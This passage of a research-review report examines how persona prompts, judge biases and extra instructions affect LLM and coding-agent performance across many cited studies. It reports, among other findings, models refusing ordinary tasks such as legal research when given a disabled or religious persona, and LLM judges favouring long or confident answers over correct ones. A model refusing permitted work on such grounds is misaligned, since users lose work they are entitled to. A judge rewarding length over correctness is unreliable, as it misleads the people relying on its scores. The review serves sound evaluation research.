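The three gains add up to 0.432 and the three losses to 0.436, so the mean change across the six scales is almost zero. (The published averages, 4.390 and 4.382, are slightly higher than the plain means, perhaps because some scales did not apply to every question.) But the role made the answers noticeably deeper and harder to follow, which the average doesn't show. A plain "expert" role also increased depth and reduced clarity, by smaller amounts.

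Whether the specialist role helped overall depended on the question. It scored slightly higher when users wanted advice, for example about chest pain (4.403 against 4.376), but lower when they wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation (4.319 against 4.435). Specialist roles scored higher in medicine and psychology, while answers without a role did best in finance, law, science and technology. Most of what a coding agent writes is closer to a technical explanation than to medical advice, so these results give little reason to expect a specialist role to help coding agents.

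### What a judge may be rewarding

Hu and colleagues encountered biased judging while building PRISM. At first they had each model score its two answers separately and selected the one with the higher score. Mistral scored the maths persona's answer higher in 68 of 100 comparisons, yet the same persona cut its maths score on MT-Bench from 9.05 to 6.10. When asked how likely two dice are to total at least 3, for example, Mistral correctly answered 35/36 without a persona. With the maths persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one. The researchers concluded that the model had scored long, step-by-step answers above correct ones, and switched to the paired comparison in step 3.

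Judges differ in how much they favour length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In some pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, almost three times as long. Llama 3.3 70B picked the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 40 points more often. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the shorter answer 12 points more often.

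Formatting had a larger effect on most of the judges. Four of the five strongly favoured answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human readers chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

Sounding like an expert may also raise an answer's score. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to pairs of answers, then swapped the labels. Swapping "Expert" and "Unknown" shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18%, compared with 7% for "Human" and "Unknown". An answer written in a role can label itself this way by opening with a phrase like "As an analyst".

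In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers to sound more or less confident while keeping the scientific content. Model reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, consistently favoured the confident versions. Part of this preference may have been a penalty for heavy hedging. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, which put them much further from normal academic prose than the confident versions were.

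Such a bias could be harmful for agents. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical judge that prefers a long, vague troubleshooting guide to the single command that would fix the fault.

Xiao and colleagues' ratings and Hu and colleagues' MT-Bench scores and refusal rates all come from judges. Only Hu and colleagues' MMLU results are scored against an answer key. A general preference for long answers can't fully explain Xiao and colleagues' results, because the judge also rated the longer persona answers lower for clarity. The higher depth ratings could still partly reflect vocabulary and tone.

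### Rules that a program can check

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* measures both judged quality and rule-following on the same tasks. Ji and colleagues collected real conversations in which a user gave a model a role and then a task. They made two versions of each opening prompt, one with the role and one without, and added identical rules to both. Each pair got one to three rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. A response passed only if it followed every rule. A judge separately rated each response's expert depth from 1 to 5.

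| Model | Followed all rules, no persona | Followed all rules, persona | Change in judged depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% | 60.1% | +0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% | 58.9% | +0.05 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.5% | 55.6% | +0.96 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 80.3% | 53.2% | +0.98 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.3% | 53.4% | +0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 58.3% | +0.39 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.9% | 52.4% | +0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% | 58.0% | −0.01 |

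The persona lowered rule-following by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. Rule-following fell most for fixed closing phrases and for rules that constrain the whole text, such as required or forbidden words and length limits. It fell less for rules about outer structure, such as titles and section labels.

In one example, the user asked for a regular expression (a text-matching pattern) to find mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German, and for a response with no commas. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern and passed. With an analyst role, it added an introduction, a usage note and an explanation, which together contained four commas. It stated that the pattern contained no commas, as instructed, so it had applied the rule to the pattern but not to the rest of its reply.

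Response length does not seem to be the main cause, although longer answers give a model more chances to make mistakes. When Ji and colleagues controlled for response length, the estimated effect of the persona barely changed.

The loss is surprisingly large and uniform. Without a persona, the models scored between 75% and 89%. With one, they all scored between 52% and 60%, and GPT-5.4 finished only 6 points ahead of a model with 4 billion parameters. Stronger models should cope better with a simple distraction, so the similar scores suggest that many of the persona prompts contained something that made the rules hard for any model to follow. The researchers removed rules that clashed with the task, but a role can bring its own habits of style, so some clashes may have remained. Another dataset might show a smaller loss. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) provides some independent support for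 the finding that personas lower scores. Its models with a persona also scored below the baseline on IFBench, another test of precise constraints, in most rounds of a conversation.

The judged gains in depth look partly real. For the four Qwen models, adjusting for answer length reduced the gain from 0.97 to 0.36, so most of it was associated with longer answers. One task asked for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Adding "as a data scientist" produced a warning that giving a lot of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The answer without the role contained only a generic prediction method.

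Ji and colleagues also had four judge models from different companies score the same 200 pairs of answers. All four rated the persona answers higher for completeness, usability and depth, though the gain in depth ranged from 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.37 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. For correctness, the Qwen and Gemini judges scored the persona answers slightly higher, while the GPT and Claude judges scored them lower.

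Hu and colleagues concluded that expert personas consistently help models follow a required format, which seems to contradict the IFEval results. But their evidence was a judge's score. In their example of a professional email, the answer without a persona scored 7 out of 10, while the persona version, which added a subject line and a numbered list of questions, scored 9. The second email may well be better, but it would probably have failed an automated check for a 40-word limit.

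### Output rules over many steps

Small lapses in following instructions can matter more in an agent's run than in a chat, because a program often reads the output and may not tolerate a stray comma or extra paragraph that a person could ignore. The agent also has to follow the rules again at every step. At GPT-5.4's rates in Ji and colleagues' test, an agent producing five equally demanding outputs would get all five right in about 30% of runs without a persona and 7% with one, assuming its lapses are independent.

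Real agents should do better than these results suggest, because few of them face a ban on commas and a harness can reject a malformed tool call so that the model tries again. The rules most at risk are those that nothing checks until the end. For example, the sample prompt for a coding agent at the start of this report asks for a summary of at most five lines that names each changed file. That request combines a length limit with required words, and compliance with both kinds of rule fell sharply under a persona. A few lines of code in the harness could check both. IFEval does not cover rules about actions, such as never editing the tests, so these results can't show whether a persona affects them.

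Longer replies also have a drawback in long tasks, because extra explanation at step 3 stays in the transcript and takes up tokens at every later step. A developer who wants the added depth could use the persona only when a person will read the output, as with a final report, and omit it when a program will. This would apply PRISM's idea of selective use without access to the model's weights, though Hu and colleagues tested that idea only on separate questions and short exchanges.

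## Can a persona unrelated to the task make an agent worse?

Some agents have personas unrelated to their task, such as the religion, gender or political party that researchers may give each agent when simulating a population. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' robustness standard is that such details should not change how well a model performs. These details sometimes changed performance a great deal on reasoning questions. The evidence for agents is weaker, and the largest reported drop probably comes from only 20 games.

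### Identity personas on reasoning questions

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, tested 19 personas that varied in race, gender, religion, disability or politics on 24 sets of questions, with subjects from law to programming. ChatGPT-3.5, their main model, scored 33% lower in relative terms when answering as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. It scored over 35% lower as a religious person than as a plain "Human".

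Refusals made up 58% of the physically disabled persona's errors and 49% of the religious persona's. In one refusal, the model gave physical disability as the reason it could not do legal research. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, the same model answered that it does not. A refusal like this would probably end an agent's run, since it contains no tool call.

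For the racial, gender and political personas, refusals made up less than 11% of the errors. The rest were wrong answers that showed no sign of the persona's influence. On college maths questions that the model answered under both personas, it scored 39% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter.

The wording of the prompts may have increased the losses. One of the three instructions was to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", and the other two stressed staying true to the identity. A plain role sentence includes no such instruction. The losses also varied with the instruction used. The physically disabled persona's average loss was 40% across all three instructions but 53% with one of them.

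Telling the model not to refuse, or not to rely on stereotypes, made little difference. Adding a relevant profession, as in "a physically disabled historian", reduced the loss considerably, but this requires the developer to know the subject in advance.

The evidence is weaker for GPT-4-Turbo, the newest model in the study. Gupta and colleagues found bias in 42% of its personas, but they counted a persona as biased if accuracy fell significantly on just one of the 24 sets. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 45% of harmless personas would be counted as biased. The study's actual test may have been stricter.

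### Demographic personas on agent tasks

Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, extended this work to agents. They tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all now superseded, with 23 personas: three genders, six races or places of origin, six religions and eight professions. The agents did household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld, shopped on a simulated website, used an operating system, queried databases and played a card game.

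Two messages before the task established each persona. In the first, the user told the model that it was now, for example, a farmer, and added some context about the role. The second was a prewritten reply in which the model agreed to help and invited a question. The baseline had neither message.

The largest drop was in the card game, where DeepSeek-V3's score fell by 26.2 points (37%), from 71.2 to 45.0, with a persona "from Africa". Operating-system and database scores mostly changed by no more than 5 points. Some personas raised scores. DeepSeek-V3's ALFWorld score rose from 86% to 92% with either a Black or an Asian persona.

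Cao and colleagues concluded that strategic reasoning and planning are especially vulnerable to personas, but the sizes of the tests suggest a simpler explanation. All five tasks come from a collection of agent tests called AgentBench. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of items in each standard test. Cao and colleagues don't state how many they used, but their scores for the ALFWorld, operating system and database tasks fit 50, 144 and 300 items exactly. ALFWorld scores, for instance, always move in steps of two points, which is one item in 50. The table averages the changes for the six race and origin personas across all three models.

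| Task | Items in test | Typical turns per item | Average change (points) | Average size of change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 20 | 30 | −12.2 | 12.9 |
| ALFWorld | 50 | 35 | +1.3 | 3.1 |
| Operating system | 144 | 8 | +0.9 | 2.0 |
| Shopping | 200 | 5 | +0.6 | 0.9 |
| Database | 300 | 5 | −0.7 | 0.9 |

The changes were larger on smaller tests, which is what chance alone would produce. The number of turns doesn't explain the harm well either, since ALFWorld has the longest tasks and its average score rose slightly.

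### How much of the change is noise?

On ALFWorld, GPT-4o-mini's baseline was 52%, or 26 of 50 tasks. The standard error of that score is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 50), or about 7 points, and a four-point change is two tasks. The model's scores correspond to 23 tasks with a male persona, 28 with a female persona and 29 with a non-binary persona. Cao and colleagues suggest that it did worse as a man because of stereotypes about housework, but the pattern depends on very few tasks.

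Every persona faced the same tasks, so comparing the runs task by task could reveal smaller effects. But even if all the changes went in the same direction, at least six tasks, or 12 points, would have to change to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. None of the race and origin personas moved an ALFWorld score by more than 6 points. Cao and colleagues mention shifts of up to 14% on this benchmark. If that means 14 points, or seven tasks, the shift could be significant on its own, but it is the largest of 69 comparisons, so it could still be due to chance.

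Cao and colleagues used deterministic decoding, but agents still vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran identical coding agents ten times on 500 tasks. Even with supposedly deterministic settings, the scores had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points. With the same variation per task, a 50-task test would have a standard deviation of about 3 to 6 points, so rerunning the baseline could often change its score by four points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova showed in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that the usual formula for standard errors also tends to understate the uncertainty on small tests.

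The drops in the card game are much larger, but so is the noise. In AgentBench's version, two teams of four fish take turns attacking each other, and some fish have a 30% chance of avoiding damage. The score weights win rate at 70% and damage inflicted at 30%.

If the test had 20 games and the score varied as much as a win rate, each score would have a standard error of 10 or 11 points, and the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 15. The 26.2-point drop would then be only 1.7 standard errors. Damage probably varies less than wins and losses, which could raise the drop to about 2.5 standard errors at most.

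The 26.2-point drop is also the worst result among 23 personas. Even if all 23 were equally good, the lowest score would, on average, fall roughly 14 to 20 points below their true level by chance. The drop on its own is therefore weak evidence of harm.

The overall pattern is stronger evidence, since 17 of the 18 card-game scores for race and origin were below their model's baseline. These results aren't independent, because each model's six personas share a single baseline, and a baseline that was high by chance would make all six look bad. But if the persona messages had no effect, each model's baseline would be equally likely to rank anywhere among its seven scores, and the chance that no more than one of the 18 persona scores would beat its baseline would be 4 in 343, or 1.2%.

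That makes a real drop in the card game fairly likely. It is not certain, because the card game stands out partly for having the most extreme result among five benchmarks, and at least three religious personas scored above the baseline.

There is little evidence that one identity does worse than another. The scores for the six race and origin personas had a standard deviation of 4.5 points for GPT-4o-mini, 11.7 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6.8 for Qwen3. With 20 games per persona, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 8 to 11 points. On a conference poster, Cao and colleagues describe the drops as "not random fluctuations but consistent, patterned failures", but they report no repeated runs or significance tests.

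### The missing control

Even if the drop in the card game is real, the identity may not be the cause. Unlike the baseline, the persona runs both assign an identity and add a short conversation before the task. In that conversation the model offers to answer questions, which is a poor introduction to a game where it must return every move in a fixed format.

A model loses this game immediately if it fails to produce a legal move in five attempts, so badly formatted replies can lose the game. When Liu and colleagues tested 27 models in 2023, 38.5% of card games ended because of badly formatted replies and another 10.2% because of invalid actions. The newer models in Cao and colleagues' study presumably make fewer such mistakes, but a persona could still make them lose games by making their replies chattier. This is plausible because personas sharply reduced rule-following in the IFEval tests.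 Cao and colleagues don't report how many games each model lost this way.

A neutral persona would separate the two explanations. Gupta and colleagues included one, "Human", and found no significant difference between it and no persona. In the card game, a test could keep the same two messages but call the model a player. If the model still scored about 12 points below the baseline, the extra conversation would be the likely cause.

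### Changing a trait inside the model

In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) induced personality traits without persona text. They changed the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. They tested eight open models with up to 14 billion parameters on six sets of questions, but not on agent tasks.

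The method first compares the model's activity on text that shows a lot of a trait with its activity on text that shows little. It selects the neurons, or individual computing units, that respond most differently. While the model answers a question, the researchers then strengthen one group of these neurons and suppress the other. For a neuron in the strengthened group,

new activation = old activation + α × reference activation

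where α sets the strength of the change. The prompt stays exactly the same, so extra instructions or a longer prompt can't explain the results. The change also applies throughout the answer, whereas a model may ignore a persona in its prompt. In *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced the method, steering a Qwen model expressed the traits more strongly and steadily than prompting did.

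Chen and colleagues tested high and low settings of five traits.

| Trait | Accuracy with high setting minus low setting (points) | Share of results in the same direction as the average |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +11.2 | 90.5% |
| Extraversion | +10.4 | 90.5% |
| Agreeableness | +6.5 | 73.8% |
| Conscientiousness | +5.8 | 88.1% |
| Neuroticism | −1.9 | 57.1% |

The table compares high settings with low ones, not with the unmodified model, so it doesn't show that developers should make their agents open and extraverted. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, all ten settings lowered average accuracy in the models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low extraversion lowered it most, by 39.5%. A trait can therefore show a large positive gap because its low setting is very harmful, even if its high setting doesn't help.

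Opposite traits also changed scores in the same direction. All ten settings lowered BBH scores and raised instruction-following scores on IFEval by 10.9% to 15.1%. If personality were responsible, high and low conscientiousness should generally have opposite effects. More likely, changing so many neurons affects the model generally, whatever trait they represent. Changing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would test this, but Chen and colleagues report no such control.

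The IFEval gains from steering contrast with the losses Ji and colleagues found when they put roles in the prompt. The test setup may have lowered the unmodified models' scores. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41.4% on IFEval, below the 7-billion-parameter version's 44.6%, although it did better on the other five tests. Either way, steering results are a poor guide to what a persona prompt will do.

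The harm to reasoning also shrank as models got larger. Within the Qwen family, the effects on BBH and school arithmetic were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion. Most agents probably run on much larger models.

Chen and colleagues also tried choosing settings for each question by finding the most similar earlier question and using the settings that had solved it. They counted a success if any of the chosen settings gave the right answer, which is a generous standard, but the method still scored 67.2% on school arithmetic, compared with 72.2% for the unmodified Llama model.

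### Predicting the direction of the effect

Whether a persona helps or hurts often depends on the model. With a Christian persona, DeepSeek-V3's score in the card game fell from 71.2 to 48.5, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o-mini did worst as a labourer, whereas Qwen3 did best as a student and lost accuracy as a developer. Cao and colleagues suggest that the models learned different associations in training. Small tests would also produce such differences by chance, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

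Telling a model about a personal crisis has similarly unclear effects. In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) placed GPT-OSS-120b in situations such as divorce or unemployment and measured its reasoning. They link these situations to lower scores in their detailed analysis, but write in their summary that such situations tend to improve reasoning.

Newer models still behave differently when given different identities. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) found 506 cases in which GPT-5.4 agents with different social identities made different everyday choices. In 13 scenarios with a choice between privacy and visibility, agents with non-binary personas took the more private option 71% of the time with GPT-5.4, 74% with a Gemini model and 77% with a Qwen model. These are differences in preference, and the agents may have been equally capable, but such preferences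 could still affect an agent's work if the user wanted the more visible option.

Reasoning before answering may reduce the influence of stereotypes. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning lowered the average bias score from 0.41 to 0.13 for GPT models and from 0.59 to 0.18 for Claude models. The changes for Gemini and Llama were small and not significant. The researchers measured stereotyped associations, not task performance, so reasoning might do less to reduce the accuracy losses that Gupta and colleagues found.

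An unrelated persona can clearly worsen performance, at least in older models prompted to imitate a person's abilities. The best evidence for agents is a probable drop in performance in one card game, and the added conversation might explain that drop. The data don't support ranking identities by how well agents perform with them. If a simulation needs such personas, its developer should include a neutral one as a control and check for refusals and formatting errors before attributing a lower score to poorer reasoning.

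## Is it the role or the extra text that changes results?

Adding a persona to an agent's prompt usually changes other things too. A page-long profile, for example, adds instructions and makes the prompt longer, and it may also bring new headings, a more formal tone and longer replies. Any of these could change how often the agent succeeds. Researchers have tested most of them on coding agents that had no special persona. Specific instructions and missing information often made a large difference, while length and tone made little. These experiments don't measure the effect of the role itself, but they identify other explanations a persona test has to rule out.

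### Comparison prompts

Each possible cause needs its own comparison prompt.

| What may change | Comparison prompt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The role | The role sentence only | "You are a senior software engineer." |
| Task specification and working methods | The same instructions without a role | "Rerun the tests after each edit." |
| How well the role fits the task | An unrelated role of equal length | "You are a senior orchestra conductor." |
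| Length | Neutral text of equal length | A passage about the weather |
| Formatting | The same words in another layout | Paragraphs instead of bullet points |
| Tone | A reworded version with the same content | Casual wording instead of formal wording |
| Amount the model writes | No role, but a request for equally detailed working | "Explain each step before you act." |

A developer who can afford only one extra comparison should usually choose the same instructions without a role, because it shows whether the role is worth keeping:

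role's contribution to a profile = success with the full profile − success with the same instructions and no role

Suppose an agent completes 50% of its tasks with neither a role nor extra instructions, 51% with the role sentence alone, 58% with the instructions alone, and 60% with both. The instructions alone add 8 points, while the role adds 1 point without them and 2 points with them. Someone who compared only the 50% and 60% results would wrongly attribute the whole 10-point gain to the "expert persona". Distinguishing the role's 1-point effect from its 2-point effect would take a very large number of runs.

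It can be difficult to remove a role without removing other instructions. OpenAI's sample Identity section, for example, also contains a browser requirement. Rewriting instructions can also change more than intended. In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026), the researchers listed the essential content of each set of instructions and checked every rewritten version against the list, but they still couldn't rule out small differences in meaning, length and emphasis.

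Text meant to be neutral can also affect results. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), models that read several proposed solutions to a problem before answering it, about 18,700 tokens in all, did worse than models that solved it from scratch. Replacing the proposals with solutions to unrelated problems reproduced much of the loss, and 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched an answer to one of those other problems. Filler text should therefore contain nothing that an agent could mistake for part of its task.

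### Length and generic advice

A role sentence is too short for its length to have much effect. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found that the latest versions of the coding agents it examined send between 29,387 and 124,873 characters with a request, mostly instructions and tool descriptions. "You are a senior software engineer." has 35 characters, or about 0.1% of the smallest of these requests. Persona profiles are long enough that their length could plausibly affect results.

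Short irrelevant passages seem to have little effect on success rates. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave coding agents a few sentences about a woman who cooks dumplings, the weather and a sleeping cat. It tested three models on 111 tasks, four times each. With the passage added, success rates fell by 3.4, 0.7 and 0.7 percentage points, but none of these drops was statistically significant.

Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, had agents write formal specifications for 31 programs in a language where familiar symbols had changed meaning. They compared two texts of 2,145 tokens each. One gave generic advice about planning, checking and revising, much like the advice in many expert profiles, and the other gave specific procedures for the task. All runs included the rules for an acceptable answer, and a third group of runs had only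 those rules.

| Model | Rules only | Rules and generic advice | Rules and specific procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 of 31 | 15 of 31 | 19 of 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 17 of 31 | 18 of 31 | 16 of 31 |

The generic advice changed the result by at most one program, so neither its content nor its length seems to have mattered much. The specific procedures may have helped GPT-5.6 Luna, but with one attempt per program, a difference of four programs could easily be due to chance.

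Longer configuration files also don't seem to make agents less likely to follow a simple rule. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function with a particular comment. Across 1,650 sessions, lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines, moving the rule within it, or adding a second file that contradicted the rule had no detectable effect on how often the agent complied. The rule was very easy to follow, so a longer file might still reduce compliance with harder instructions.

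### Context files that agents follow without doing better

Context files such as AGENTS.md are a good test of extra instructions because coding agents load them for every task, as they would a profile. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from popular Python projects, and on a new set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written context files. An agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests for the task.

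Each agent worked without a context file and with a model-generated one. On the new tasks, it also worked with the developers' file. The table gives success rates on those tasks, each with a standard error of about 4 points.

| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
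| Qwen3 30B Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Generated files lowered average success by about 2 points on the new tasks and half a point on SWE-bench Lite. The developers' files raised average success by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant. For the developers' files, the p-value of 0.21 implies a range of roughly −1 to +6 points, so a modest benefit remains possible. Generated files also raised the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks.

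The agents followed the files' instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files. Much of the extra work came from instructions about testing. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing section from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost on the new tasks fell from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, with no significant change in success. A profile that tells an agent to be thorough could likewise make it do more work without completing more tasks.

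The generated files probably failed to help because they mostly repeated what the agents could read elsewhere. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the projects, generated files improved success by 2.7% on average for the three models they retested. File length had no clear relationship with success.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness. Claude Code completed 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The study had only 17 tasks, too few to reliably detect even a 30-point effect. In one near miss, the agent wrote code that retried after a failure instead of refreshing a login token before it expired. Khatri concluded that such failures came from poor implementation rather than missing facts about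 the project.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding on cost. The researchers ran Codex on 124 small code changes from 10 projects, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md file. With the file, median running time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and median output fell by 17%. The researchers didn't test whether the code was correct, so their results don't conflict with the findings on success.

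Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagreed because they tested different agents, and describes the four that Gloaguen and colleagues tested as Claude models, but only one was. Another was Codex with GPT-5.2, a model closely related to the one Lulla and colleagues used. That agent's average cost rose from $0.38 to $0.54 when it had the developers' files.

The tasks and the contents of the files are more likely explanations. Lulla and colleagues included only changes of up to 100 lines, and chose projects whose files described the code's structure and conventions. Finding the right place may be most of the work on a small change, so a good description could save time. Khatri's results show how much the content can matter. One project's file said that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and its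 average time fell from 45 to 34 minutes. That comparison covers only a few tasks, but it fits the other results, in which instructions to test more added work.

### Procedures that supply missing knowledge

Agents gained much more in Li, Liu and colleagues' *SkillsBench* (2026). A skill is a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an agent can open when needed. Human experts selected the skills for 87 tasks in areas such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

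The gains were largest in fields where models are likely to lack the right procedure. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering. This fits the results on context files. A skill can supply a specialist method the agent doesn't know, while a generated context file mostly repeats the project's documentation. Skills can also contain working code, which a role sentence doesn't provide.

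More text didn't always bring larger gains. Compact skills added 19.0 points and standard-length ones 21.5, but comprehensive documentation added only 0.7. These skills belonged to different tasks, so length may not be the cause. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no neutral text of equal length as a control. Zhai and colleagues' results with generic advice suggest that such a control would show little gain, although their tasks were very different.

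The average gain probably overstates what a developer would see, because the researchers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which favours tasks where skills help. Another limit, which *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out, is that most tests of skills supply the right one for the task, whereas a working agent has to choose from whatever its owner has installed.

*Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) tested whether a skill's name matters when models solve logic and maths problems. A skill's name is a little like a job title, since it labels a kind of expertise without explaining how to do the work. Renaming a skill left its effect largely intact, but replacing its procedure under the same name removed the largest gains. Job titles may work differently from skill names, but persona studies need this kind of comparison, which changes the label and the instructions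 separately.

### One changed instruction

A single instruction can have a large effect. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of already fixed bugs. The right response was to leave the code alone, apart from its tests and documentation. The researchers varied only the instruction that accompanied the report.

| Instruction | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone |
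|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 36.5% | 56.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 47.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no change | 88.5% | 80.5% |

GPT-5.4 mini's results differed by 52 points between the best and worst instructions. Telling the model to reproduce the bug made it 13 points less likely to leave working code alone, even though this sounds like sensible advice from a senior engineer. It did much better when the instruction also said that making no change was acceptable. If a profile contained either version, someone testing only the whole profile could easily mistake the instruction's effect for the role's.

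The best instruction, which gave agents the option to make no change, also made GPT-5.4 mini more likely to skip changes that were needed. On 150 tasks where an earlier fix was incomplete or wrong, the model wrongly left the code alone 77.3% of the time with the bug report alone, and 93.6% of the time with the option to make no change. On a benchmark made up only of fixed bugs, the instruction would have looked like a clear improvement.

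### Missing information and tone

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) separated the information in a request from its style. The researchers started with 381 coding tasks from standard benchmarks, where bug reports are usually long and formal, whereas real users write things like "this crashes on empty input, fix it." They divided each report into types of information, such as the observed failure, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce the bug. They could then remove one type at a time or rewrite the whole report in a casual style.

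Seven models completed 6.4 percentage points fewer tasks on average when the requests resembled those of real users. The researchers looked for the cause with four of the models, running each version of the tasks three times:

- Casual wording with all the information intact changed success on bug fixes by 0.0 points on average and on new features by −1.8. None of the eight individual changes was significant.
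- Removing the reproduction steps, the details of the user's system and miscellaneous information lowered success on bug fixes by only 1.8 points in total.
- Removing the desired behaviour then lowered it by another 8.0 points, with a significant loss in every model.

The desired behaviour is part of the task specification because it says what the corrected program should do. In requests for new features, the most useful addition was the reason for the feature, which added 3.4 points on average, though only one model's gain was significant. These agents typically took more than 40 steps per task, so the tests resemble long tasks much more closely than single-question tests do. However, they concern the tone of the user's request, and an agent that has to adopt a tone itself might behave differently.

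*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop, but its personas belong to simulated users. The agents had no assigned persona and never saw the users' profiles in the main test. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Terra to simulate four different users requesting each of 74 website tasks. Nine models met an average of 68.9% of the requirements with the original instructions. That share fell to 50.4% with simulated experts, 44.5% with busy professionals, 41.4% with young adults and 40.2% with older adults.

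The simulated users often changed the task as well as the wording. In one case, an older user wanted to hire a freelancer but asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer, and the automatic checker marked this as a failure, but the simulated user gave it five out of five.

Li and colleagues looked for the main cause of the lower score in each of the 1,230 runs that scored below the same model's run with the original instructions. In 17.1% of them, the user had never mentioned the missing requirements, and in 11.2%, the agent had stopped because the user wanted it to. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user had asked for and still got something wrong. That last figure may partly reflect chance, because each model ran once per request with random sampling, so some runs would have scored lower even with identical wording.

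Adding the user's profile to the agent's prompt didn't solve the problem. With GPT-6 Astra, it lowered completion by 2.7 points on information-finding tasks and raised it by 2.8 points on action-taking tasks, but only the loss was statistically significant. Forcing the agent to ask the user a question before acting didn't help either.

### Formatting

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. Accuracy in some models varied by up to 76 percentage points, according to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026). Later work compared plain text with structured formats on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to the format but still affected by it.

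Rewording a prompt has had large effects too. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B, another old model. A persona test should therefore include several rewordings of the baseline prompt. If their scores vary by 5 points, a 3-point gain from a persona is weak evidence that the persona helped.

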